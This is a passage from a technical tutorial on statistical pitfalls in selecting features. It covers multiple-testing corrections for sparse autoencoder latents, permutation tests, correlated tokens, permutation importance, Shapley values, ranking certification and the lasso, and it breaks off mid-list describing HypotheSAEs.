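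| Correction | Typical threshold | True selections | False selections | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 0.05 | 0.05 | 40 | 1,636 | 1× |
| BH, 0.1 | 0.00014 | 40 | 4.4 | 2.8× |
| BY, 0.1 | 0.000011 | 40 | 0.4 | 3.5× |
| Bonferroni, 0.05 | 0.0000015 | 40 | 0.05 | 4.1× |

Lowering the significance threshold by a factor of 32,768 raises the minimum significant estimate from 2.0 standard errors to only 4.8, and four times as much data is enough to compensate. Reviews are cheap to collect, so it often makes sense to gather more of them rather than use a weaker correction.

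### The resolution of a permutation test

Permutation tests have a limit of their own. Under the null hypothesis, the real labelling is no different from a shuffled one, so the real statistic is equally likely to take any rank among itself and the *B* shuffled ones. It therefore beats them all with a probability of 1/(*B* + 1). If *b* of the shuffled statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

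*p* = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1),

which can never be below 1/(*B* + 1).

Many programs compute *b*/*B* instead, which can be zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, *b*/*B* is at most 0.05 when *b* is 0 or 1, which happens under the null hypothesis with a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if none is related to the outcome, and they remain significant after any correction because zero is below every threshold.

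The correct formula avoids false zeros, but with too few shuffles its smallest possible p-value can be too large for any latent to pass the correction. Bonferroni at 0.05 over 32,768 latents needs p-values of at most 0.05/32,768, which requires at least 655,359 shuffles. The requirement for BH depends on how many latents pass. At a level of 0.1, a search that selects 40 latents has a threshold of 1/8,192, which 8,191 shuffles can reach. With only 1,000 shuffles, BH can't select any latents unless at least 328 pass together.

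A small dataset limits how low a permutation test's p-value can go, and more shuffling can't lower that limit. *How do my distributions differ?* points out that *n* observations have only a finite number of distinct labellings. Ten positive and ten negative reviews can be labelled in 184,756 ways, which is too few for any latent to pass a Bonferroni correction over 32,768 latents, however strong its association with the label.

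For a simple statistic such as a difference in means, 655,359 shuffles are practical because the activities are already stored and the model need not run again. With 1,000 reviews, the shuffles take about 21 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. That many shuffles become impractical when each one requires fitting a new model. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by fitting a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the largest shuffled statistics, those above some cut-off. The p-value is then the share of shuffled statistics above the cut-off, multiplied by the fitted probability that a statistic above the cut-off is at least as large as the real one.

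This extrapolation depends heavily on the fitted shape ξ. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shuffled statistics exceed the cut-off, and the real statistic exceeds it by ten times the fitted scale. If ξ is 0, the p-value is 0.05 × *e*⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000002. If ξ is 0.1, it is about 0.00005. If ξ is −0.1, the curve ends at the real statistic and the p-value is zero. Fifty values are too few to distinguish these shapes reliably, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.14. Peschel and colleagues constrain the fit so that the curve always extends past the real statistic, and they report accurate p-values in simulations with t-tests and rank tests. The constraint prevents false zeros but adds no information about the far tail, so it is worth running more shuffles for a latent near the threshold.

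### Counting tokens as independent observations

The tests so far assume that the observations are independent. Sparse autoencoders produce an activity for every token, so 1,000 reviews of 200 tokens each give 200,000 activities per feature. Testing on all of them as separate observations would violate the assumption, because tokens from the same review share a topic, an author and a verdict, and their activities are correlated.

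The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same text. When all *n* tokens in a text carry the same label, the variance of a difference in means is larger than the independent-token formula implies by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)ρ.

With 200 tokens and an intraclass correlation of ρ = 0.05, this factor is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The analyst therefore understates the variance by a factor of about 11 and the standard error by a factor of 3.3. A nominal 5% test rejects the null hypothesis when the difference exceeds 1.96 of the analyst's standard errors. That equals 0.59 true standard errors, a threshold that chance alone exceeds about 55% of the time. Even if ρ were 0.01, the test would reject a true null hypothesis 26% of the time.

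Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this. The Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents is 4.81 of the standard errors the test calculates, which equals 1.45 true standard errors here. If every latent had an intraclass correlation of 0.05, about 15% of the null latents (about 4,800) would pass. A permutation test that shuffles labels among tokens has the same flaw, because permutation tests assume that the observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis, as Phipson and Smyth note.

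The remedy is to test at the level of texts:

1. Reduce each latent's activity on a text to one number, such as its mean, its maximum, or the share of tokens on which it is active.
2. Test the association between these 1,000 numbers and the 1,000 verdicts.
3. If using permutations, shuffle the verdicts among whole texts.

Summarising each text by its maximum can mislead, because a maximum tends to be higher in longer texts. If favourable reviews are longer, a latent unrelated to sentiment may appear to be linked to the verdict, so the analyst should use texts of equal length or a different summary. If a statistic has no simple summary per text, the analyst can resample whole texts instead. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) repeatedly resamples documents rather than tokens to compute uncertainty intervals for how well autoencoders trained from different random starts agree.

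Sometimes even texts are not independent. Guo and colleagues built their prompts from templates, combining 51 countries with 20 sentence patterns in their test of country capitals. Prompts with the same country or pattern may produce much of the same activity in the model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals assume independence between groups of prompts, and suggest treating templates as clusters in future work.

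### Corrections in published searches

Guo and colleagues used BH at 0.05 to choose latents in four models, with 7,063 prompts from eleven tasks. The p-values came from a measure of each latent's importance for predicting the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Model | Latents in the autoencoder | Tested after screening | Selected for at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 679 | 41 |
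| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 329 | 140 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 648 | 287 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 396 | 20 |

A screen had already removed at least 97% of the latents based on how often they were active. The screen didn't use the outcome, so BH had to correct only for the remaining latents. But the tests were probably far from independent. By a rough estimate, for at least 96% of the selected latents, the other directions in the analysis predicted more than 90% of the variation along the latent's own direction. Whether BH kept the FDR at 5% therefore depends on a condition that is hard to check. BY would have lowered the thresholds by a factor of 6 to 7.

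Guo and colleagues also applied BH to each task separately. If no latent mattered in any of the eleven tasks, each task would still have up to a 5% chance of yielding a false selection, and the chance of at least one across the study could reach 43% if the tasks were independent. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, similarly tested which words differed between groups by applying BH to all the words within each comparison, but not across its nine domains and several models. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive and recommends a hierarchical correction for later studies. Correcting within each task is defensible if the analyst makes a separate claim about each task, but not if the analyst reports only the tasks with the best results.

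Other studies use looser rules. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which trains sparse autoencoders on models of brain recordings, calls a latent significantly associated with a class when its p-value is below 0.05. On its own, this threshold lets through one in twenty latent-class pairs that have no real association. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used 10,000 shuffles and applied Bonferroni correction "where applicable". That is enough shuffles to apply the correction at the 0.05 level for up to 500 tests.

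An uncorrected threshold does less harm when many of the claims are true. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether 141 latents in a model of protein structure had a recognisable meaning. In each trial, a judge had to pick which of five examples didn't belong. At a threshold of 0.05, 61 latents passed. If all 141 were meaningless, about seven would pass by luck, so at most about 12% of the 61 are likely to be false. The paper's own results use a stricter rule, which requires an accuracy of at least 50% where guessing gives 20%. This corresponds to a p-value of at most 0.001 and about 0.14 expected false selections, so the rule largely takes the place of a formal correction.

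### Errors that remain after correction

A correction covers only the tests the analyst counts. An analyst who tries five layers and three ways of summarising activity has run 15 searches. Correcting the best search only for its own 32,768 tests leaves out the tests in the other 14.

The FDR guarantee also no longer holds if the analyst reports only a selection from the corrected list. Suppose BH returns 44 latents, four of which are null, and the analyst reports the eight with the clearest descriptions. All four null latents could be among those eight. The analyst should report the full list or test the chosen eight on held-out reviews.

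The FDR is also a proportion of latents, not concepts. If an autoencoder has split one real concept into 100 near-duplicate latents and all of them pass, BH at 0.1 will admit about 11 null latents as well. About 10% of the selected latents are then false, which meets the target, but a reader who groups the duplicates will see one real concept and up to 11 false ones.

An association can also pass correction and still be misinterpreted. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some activations of a language model with random weights correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05. A correction should remove these weak correlations, according to the paper. But a simple classifier trained on the same random activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. For the latents that passed BH in Guo and colleagues'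 study, regressing the model's output on activation along the latent's direction typically gave an effect 20 to 35 times as large as the estimated effect of a small steering push.

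## Measuring the importance of input factors

An analyst studying input factors can do more than look for associations, because rerunning the model on altered inputs takes little compute. Suppose a bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will default, using a table with one row per applicant and one column per factor. The analyst wants to know which columns matter most.

### Permutation importance

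*Permutation importance*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much worse the model predicts after the analyst scrambles one column:

1. Compute the model's average error on the table.
2. Shuffle the values in column *j* among the rows, leaving every other column in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and compute the average error again.
4. Take the increase in error as the importance of factor *j*, averaged over several shuffles.

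Unlike a permutation test, this method shuffles a factor rather than the outcomes, and it gives a score with no p-value attached.

Shuffling a factor's column increases a linear model's squared error by an average of 2β² times the column's variance per row, where β is the factor's coefficient. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this holds however strongly the columns correlate. It fails for more flexible models, because shuffling one of two correlated columns creates rows unlike any in the training data. For example, if the analyst shuffles age but not years of employment, the table will contain 22-year-olds with 30 years of employment.

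Shuffling one of two correlated factors often creates rows unlike the real data. If two standard Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.9, they differ by more than 1.34 in only about 0.3% of real rows, but in about 34% of rows after one factor is shuffled. The model's output on those rows depends on how it extrapolates.

Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in simulations. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Factors *x*₁ to *x*₅ had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only *x*₁ and *x*₂ were correlated, at 0.9. With 2,000 rows, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks ranked *x*₁ and *x*₂ above the three other factors with the same weight, and often above the factor with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked the factors in the correct order.

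More data helped only partly. In a second simulation, *x*₁ and *x*₂ had a weight of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting from the least important. At high correlations it never fell below 5, even with 5,000 rows.

To see the mechanism in a simpler case, let *y* = *x*₁ plus noise, so that *x*₂ has no influence, and let the two factors again have a correlation of 0.9. The data lie along a diagonal, leaving two corners of the square nearly empty. A decision tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training rows in the same rectangle. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some data, and it extends along *x*₁ in some trees and along *x*₂ in others. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore vary with *x*₂, and shuffling moves many rows there. Neural networks fail differently, in that the predictions of 100 networks trained on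 such data varied far more from one network to another in the corners than near the diagonal.

The score correctly describes the forest, whose output changes when *x*₂ moves into an empty corner. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that *x*₂ influences the outcome, or that *x*₂ matters much to the forest's predictions for real applicants.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is *conditional permutation*, which keeps the model but replaces column *j* with values drawn from its distribution given the other columns. Another is to remove the column, retrain the model and measure the increase in error. A third is to shuffle the column and then retrain, which keeps the number of inputs the same. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these methods ranked the factors in the same order, up to random variation.

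The scores can be very different. Suppose *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *e*, where both factors are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and the model has learned this formula exactly.

| Method | Increase in squared error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle *x*₁ | 2.00 | None |
| Draw *x*₁ from its distribution given *x*₂ | 0.38 | A model of each factor given the others |
| Remove *x*₁ and retrain | 0.19 | One new model per factor |
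| Remove both factors and retrain | 3.80 | One new model per pair |

Removing *x*₁ barely reduces the model's performance because *x*₂ supplies most of the same information. These remedies therefore measure conditional association, so two identical features would each score zero. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. A table with 300 columns has 44,850 pairs to check.

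The choice of method can change which factors an analyst selects from real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 factors. Temperature appeared important when they only shuffled its values, but quite unimportant when they also retrained the model after shuffling.

Retraining also produces a different model from the bank's, so the result shows how well the data predict defaults without the column, but little about how the bank's model uses it. For a language model, retraining once per word is infeasible. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the published version of the work, says in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

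Conditional permutation leaves the bank's model alone but needs the distribution of each factor given all the others, which the analyst rarely knows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose an approximation:

1. Convert each column to normal scores, so that its lowest value becomes the lowest quantile of a Gaussian, and so on.
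2. Predict column *j* from the others, and shuffle the prediction errors among the rows.
3. Add the shuffled errors back to the predictions, and convert the results to the original scale.

The new rows follow the original distribution if the normal scores are jointly Gaussian. Borgonovo and colleagues report that this method identifies the important factors much better, but one of their test cases is Hooker and Mentch's simulation, which satisfies this assumption by construction. Word counts and other factors that are mostly zero don't satisfy it. A second proposal, which doesn't need the assumption, keeps the altered rows close to real ones by moving each factor only to the edges of a small interval around its real value.

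### The Shapley value

Removing factors one at a time gives duplicates no credit. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, avoids this by adding the factors in every possible order. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output for an applicant when only the factors in the set *S* are known. With *d* factors, the Shapley value of factor *j* is

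φⱼ = (1/*d*!) × the sum over all orderings of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* contains the factors that come before *j* in the ordering. The values for one applicant add up to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output. SHAP, a widely used software package, applies this idea to machine learning models.

An exact calculation needs *v* for every set of factors, which means over a million sets for 20 columns. So analysts usually estimate the values by sampling:

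1. Draw a random ordering of the factors.
2. Add the factors in that order, recording how much each one changes *v*.
3. Repeat, and average the recorded changes for each factor.

The average is unbiased, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of orderings.

### Conditional and interventional versions

The definition does not specify how to treat the factors outside *S*. The *conditional* version averages the model's output over the values these factors tend to take given the values of the factors in *S*. The *interventional* version averages the output over the values that the factors outside *S* take in the whole population, regardless of the values of the factors in *S*.

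Suppose the model is *f* = *x*₁, so it ignores *x*₂. Both factors are standard Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and the applicant has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1.

| Known factors | Conditional *v* | Interventional *v* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when *x*₂ alone is known. In the conditional version, learning that *x*₂ = 1 raises the expected value of *x*₁ to 0.9. If *x*₂ comes first in the ordering, it gets 0.9 and *x*₁ gets the remaining 0.1. If *x*₁ comes first, it gets 1 and *x*₂ gets nothing. Averaging the two orderings gives Shapley values of 0.55 for *x*₁ and 0.45 for *x*₂. In the interventional version, the values are 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂.

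Despite its name, the conditional Shapley value mixes conditional association, as defined earlier, with marginal association. The 0.45 is the average of what *x*₂ adds on its own (0.9) and what it adds once *x*₁ is known (0). An analyst who claims that the model uses *x*₂ has made a false discovery, and sampling more orderings will only make the estimate of 0.45 more precise.

### The case for each version

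*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding quantities are causally related in the world. To find the effect of setting one input, the analyst should therefore leave the distribution of the others unchanged. In the paper's main example, *f* = *x*₁ again, and the two factors are binary and always equal. The conditional version then splits the credit equally between *x*₁ and *x*₂, even though *f* does not depend on *x*₂.

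In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's factors by each version, and set the top factors to their average values one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional Shapley value is β(*x* − μ), where μ is the factor's average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the analyst sets the factor to μ.

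For the conditional version, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated factors and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. The fitted model here was only a means of learning about the biology. An analyst with the same aim could also fit a model that shares weight among correlated genes, and Chen and colleagues found that interventional values then spread the credit too.

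The conditional version can also reveal proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index, and the index still received credit because it correlates with factors the model did use. A protected characteristic that a bank has removed from its table could receive credit in the same way. That would be useful evidence that the model could discriminate indirectly, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

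The main objection to the interventional version, as to shuffling, is that it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because implausible inputs can inflate the scores of highly correlated factors. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including that the conditional one requires a further model of how the factors are related. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that computes interventional values only on inputs that resemble the data.

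The interventional version is the better default for showing that a factor influences this model's output, because it always gives a factor the model ignores a score of zero. When a high-scoring factor correlates strongly with others, the analyst should also check whether its score comes from implausible rows.

### Three sources of error in a ranking

Whichever score the analyst picks, the ranking may change when someone repeats the analysis.

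| Source of error | What to repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo error | The random orderings, with the same model and data | More orderings |
| Sampling error in the data | The choice of applicants | More applicants |
| Variation between models | The training, from a new random start | Averaging over models |

Which of these matters depends on the claim. For a claim about one finished model's output for one applicant, Monte Carlo error is the main concern. Claims about the model's general behaviour are also subject to sampling error, because the analyst averages scores over a limited number of applicants. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, sampling error alone gives the average over 100 applicants a standard error of 0.03, and using more orderings can't reduce it. Variation between models matters when the claim is about the world, as in the gene example,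 because another equally good model might rely on different factors.

Low error from one source does not imply low error from the others. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how well the scores of different factors separate over repeated runs. On two datasets, SHAP was perfectly stable by this measure because its scores barely changed from run to run, which shows only that Monte Carlo error was negligible. Using too few runs can also exaggerate the separation, as happened on one dataset with five runs.

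Sampling error can also be small. *φ-Table* (2025) compared average SHAP rankings from 50, 100 and 300 observations with a reference ranking based on up to 600, and even the rankings from 50 were close to the reference. For a dataset of bicycle rentals, the ranking was stable, but the simplified table built from it still matched the model relatively poorly.

### How many orderings a ranking needs

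The closer two scores are, the more samples it takes to order them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate the number of samples per factor as

*n* = (*z*/(φᵢ − φⱼ))² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²),

where σᵢ and σⱼ are the standard deviations of the recorded changes, and *z* is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.25 and both standard deviations are 0.5, *n* is about 768. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.29, it is about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic, because a test with 768 samples would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about half the time. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 2,100.

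To identify the top *k* factors, in any order, an analyst only has to separate the *k*th score from the next one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) derives a guarantee for this without assuming that the estimates are normally distributed. With 20 factors, changes between −1 and 1, and a gap of 0.05 between the two scores, its bound requires about 21,400 orderings for 95% confidence. It also covers using a trained network to approximate *v*. If the network's error on any set can reach ε, each Shapley value can be wrong by up to 2ε, and no number of orderings can guarantee the top *k* when the gap is below 4ε. The same caution applies to conditional Shapley values, which depend on a fitted model of how the factors are related.

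Sampling can be more efficient when only the top *k* factors matter. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, compare factors on related sets. Random variation then tends to shift the factors' recorded changes in the same direction, so it partly cancels when one change is subtracted from the other. If the changes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, this cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of five. Some of their methods also concentrate samples on factors near the cut-off. They found that the best method for estimating every score wasn't necessarily the best for finding the top *k*.

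### Certifying a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker also give a procedure for checking a ranking after the fact:

1. Test the top factor against every factor below it, using a p-value that allows for its having been picked because its score was highest.
2. If the largest of these p-values is at most α, certify the top factor and repeat the test for the next one.
3. Stop at the first factor that fails.

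If the scores are independent and normally distributed with known variances, all certified ranks are correct with probability at least 1 − α. Goldwasser and Hooker tested this procedure, and a similar one that certifies the top five features as a set, on 30 inputs from each of five datasets, repeating the sampling 50 times per input. The error rate did not exceed α on any input when α was 5%, 10% or 20%. Runs that certified nothing counted as correct, which partly explains the low error rates.

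On the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 factors, the procedure could not confirm even the top factor for more than a quarter of the inputs at α = 0.05. An applicant who asked for the main reason for a refusal might get a different answer if the bank ran the same software again.

Adding samples until a ranking passes its test produces too many errors, because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two alternatives. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid whenever the analyst stops, but in nine of ten settings it failed to certify the order of the top five on the inputs tested. When StableSHAP can't separate two factors, it discards their samples and draws as many new ones as the formula above gives. It certified an order in all ten settings. The new samples make each test independent, but a close pair that needs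 several tests can still be ranked wrongly in any of them. StableSHAP's highest error rates reached the permitted 10% and 20% in some settings but never exceeded them.

Certification deals with errors in the order of the scores, but doesn't test whether the score measures what the analyst claims. In the example of *f* = *x*₁, the procedure would rank *x*₂, which *f* doesn't depend on, above any factor with a conditional Shapley value below 0.45, and would do so with high confidence given enough samples.

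### Averaging over models and training epochs

When factors are nearly identical, retraining can reverse their ranking. One model may rely on *x*₁ and another, equally accurate, on its near-copy *x*₂. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either declare a tie or be wrong about at least one of them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim more generally, in *The Attribution Impossibility*, that no ranking of collinear factors can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete (without ties) at once.

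An analyst who wants to learn about the data rather than about one model can average importance scores over many models. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the same image classifier from five random starts and found that the importance scores of the best models correlated poorly between runs. Averaging each run's scores over all its training epochs (passes through the data) made the runs agree much better on handwritten digits, but only slightly better on colour photographs.

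They then tested whether averaging improves selection. They simulated 1,000 observations of 500 factors, 25 of which influenced the outcome, and saved the importance scores from 90,000 combinations of network depth, penalty and epoch. They selected factors using knockoffs, the synthetic copies that a later section explains, with a target FDR of 20%. At a medium signal strength, the results were

| Scores used for selection | Power |
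|---|---|
| The model with the lowest validation error | 0.527 |
| Average of the 500 models with the lowest validation error | 0.559 |
| Average of 500 models sampled by their influence | 0.600 |
| The most powerful single model, known only in hindsight | 0.615 |

"Influence" here means statistical leverage, a measure of how unusual a model's scores are compared with the rest. The average false discovery rate (FDR) stayed under control, so the extra power did not come from a looser limit on false discoveries.

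On real data, the number of features selected depended on which models were averaged. In a study of Alzheimer's disease with 7,596 protein measurements, the best single model selected 46 proteins, and averages over 100 good models selected 60 or 61. Averaging over all 4,000 saved models selected only 8, probably because many of them were poorly trained. Nobody knows which proteins are truly relevant, so the longer lists are evidence of greater power only if the FDR was also under control on these data. The averaged scores describe a collection of models, so they can't explain a decision by any one of them.

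## Selecting features jointly with the lasso and repeated subsampling

Testing one latent at a time can establish only marginal associations. A single regression on all the latents can show which ones still help predict the verdict once the others are known. But when there are more latents than reviews, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the data perfectly, so the regression needs another constraint. The *lasso* adds a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero and selects the latents whose coefficients are not zero.

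### How the penalty removes features

The lasso chooses coefficients *b*₁, …, *b*ₚ for the *p* candidate features to minimise

½ × (sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*b*ₚ|).

A larger λ leaves fewer features in the model. Before fitting the model, analysts scale every feature so that its squared values sum to 1. Otherwise a feature with small values would need a larger coefficient and so incur a larger penalty.

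If a single feature has an ordinary least-squares coefficient of *z*, moving its lasso coefficient from zero towards *z* by a small amount *d* lowers the first term by about |*z*|*d* and raises the penalty by λ*d*. The move therefore lowers the total only if |*z*| is greater than λ, in which case the lasso shrinks *z* towards zero by λ. Otherwise the coefficient stays at zero. With λ = 0.3, a *z* of 0.8 becomes 0.5 and a *z* of 0.2 becomes 0. Ridge regression penalizes the squared coefficients instead. That penalty is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks coefficients but doesn't remove any.

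When there are many features, the same comparison applies to the residual, the part of the outcome that the fitted model leaves unexplained. A feature stays out of the model as long as

|sum over reviews of (feature × residual)| ≤ λ.

As the analyst lowers λ, features enter the model one after another, and occasionally one leaves. Statisticians call this sequence of models the *lasso path*.

If the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus independent noise, a feature with a true weight of zero is null for the conditional claim. Several things can make the lasso give such a feature a nonzero coefficient, so a nonzero coefficient alone does not show that a feature is non-null.

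### A penalty tuned for prediction

Most analysts choose λ by *cross-validation*. They fit the model on part of the data with many values of λ, measure the prediction error on the rest, and keep the value with the lowest error. This usually gives a penalty that is too weak for selecting features.

Suppose 20 of 512 uncorrelated features are linked to the verdict and the other 492 are null. Each linked feature has a true coefficient of 10 standard errors, so it is very easy to detect.

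| λ, in standard errors | Linked features selected | Null features selected | Total squared error in the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 66 | 87 |
| 3.1 | 20 | 1 | 212 |

The stronger penalty selects features almost perfectly, but it also shrinks each of the 20 large coefficients by 3.1 standard errors, which makes the predictions worse. The best penalty for prediction is about 1.5. At that value, 66 of the selected features (about 77%) are null, but their coefficients are so close to zero that they do little harm to the predictions.

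In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used real measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium, and of how much vitamin B2 each sample produced. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, using the same shuffle for every gene to preserve the correlations between them. The cross-validated lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

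### False discoveries along the lasso path

A different λ would have worked in the example with 512 features. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that sometimes no λ works, even when the features are independent and the effects are very strong.

In their main simulation, 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent Gaussian features determined an outcome through 200 linked features, each with a coefficient of 4, plus noise with a variance of 1. The problem is easy for ordinary least squares. Ranking the features by the size of their least-squares coefficients puts the 200 linked features on top almost every time. The lasso did worse in all 100 repetitions:

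- On average, it selected only 32 of the linked features before the first null one entered.
- The first null feature always entered before the lasso had found 44% of the linked ones.
- By the time the last linked feature entered, at least 22 null features had already done so, and in some runs as many as 54. On average, 15% of the selected features were null at that point.

This happens because a λ large enough to keep out half of the linked features also shrinks the coefficients of the other half far below their true values. The missing part of each effect stays in the residual. Across many features, these missing parts together behave like noise, and some of the 800 null features happen to correlate with that noise strongly enough to pass the threshold λ. Stronger effects don't help, because the missing parts grow in proportion.

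Su and colleagues prove this for independent Gaussian features in large problems where the ratio of observations to features, δ, and the share of features that are linked, ε, stay fixed. For each share of linked features found, they derive a minimum share of null features among those selected. No choice of λ can go below this minimum, even if there is no noise and the analyst chooses λ after seeing the data. For the simulation above, with δ = 1.01 and ε = 0.2, their formula gives a minimum of 15% when the lasso has found every linked feature, which matches the simulated average.

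The limit comes from the lasso's penalty, not from the selection problem itself. Su and colleagues prove that a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients, whatever their size, can separate linked and null features perfectly when the effects are strong enough. But the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The problem is also milder when few features are linked. In simulations with 1,000 observations, 1,000 features and very strong effects, null features entered well ahead of linked ones only when the number of linked features exceeded *n*/(2 ln *p*), which is about 72. For 1,000 reviews and 32,768 latents, this limit is about 48, so the running example's 50 linked latents would be close to it even if all the latents were independent. The lasso can still select null features below the limit. In a simulation just under it, with 250 observations and 18 linked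 features among 1,000, an average of 13.4% of the selected features were null by the time the lasso had found all 18. Su and colleagues mention that some statisticians recommend the lasso only for screening, which would leave the final selection to a test on held-out data.

### Near-duplicate latents

The lasso chooses almost arbitrarily among near-duplicate latents. If two latents are exact copies, only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions. A coefficient of 0.4 on one copy has the same penalty as 0.2 on each, so the lasso has no unique solution.

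With near-copies, tiny differences in the sample settle the matter. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.500 and 0.496 with the verdict. If all three variables have the same scale, *x*₁ enters the model when λ falls to 0.500. Its coefficient is then 0.500 − λ, and the link between *x*₂ and the residual is

0.496 − 0.99 × (0.500 − λ) = 0.001 + 0.99λ.

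This is below λ until λ falls to 0.1, so the lasso selects *x*₁ and leaves out *x*₂ for every λ between 0.1 and 0.5. But with 1,000 reviews, the 0.004 gap between the two correlations is only about one standard error, so a new sample could easily reverse the choice. An analyst who compared the two selections might then wrongly conclude that the first was a chance result.

Grouping near-duplicate latents before fitting the lasso and reporting that the group was selected is safer than naming one latent as the explanation. Determining whether the model uses *x*₁, *x*₂ or both requires an intervention.

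### P-values after selection

If an analyst fits an ordinary regression to the features that the lasso selected, using the same reviews, the p-values will be too small. In the example with 512 features and λ = 1.5 standard errors, the lasso selects a null feature only if its estimate is at least 1.5 standard errors from zero, which happens 13.4% of the time. Of the null features it selects, 37% have an ordinary p-value below 0.05, when only 5% should.

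*Selective inference* corrects the p-value by conditioning on the selection. It calculates how often a null feature would have an estimate as large as the observed one, counting only datasets in which the lasso would have made the same selection. In this example, the corrected p-value is the ordinary one divided by 0.134. An estimate of 1.96 standard errors then has a p-value of 0.37, and an estimate must be 2.71 standard errors to reach 0.05.

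When features are correlated, the analyst conditions on the whole set of selected features and usually also on the signs of their coefficients. The outcomes that would lead to the same set and signs satisfy linear inequalities, which confine each estimate to an interval. The p-value comes from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of that interval. This calculation requires Gaussian noise and a λ fixed in advance, because choosing λ by cross-validation is itself part of the selection. The test can also have little power when the estimate lies near an end of its interval. Testing on held-out reviews avoids these requirements but leaves fewer reviews for the selection. Either way, the analyst must correct for the number of features selected.

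### From selected latents to testable descriptions

HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, uses this kind of selection to generate hypotheses about texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes it in three steps:

1. Convert each document into an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its content), and use a sparse autoencoder to re-describe the embedding as latents.
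2. Use a statistical model such as the lasso to select a set number of latents that best predict the outcome.
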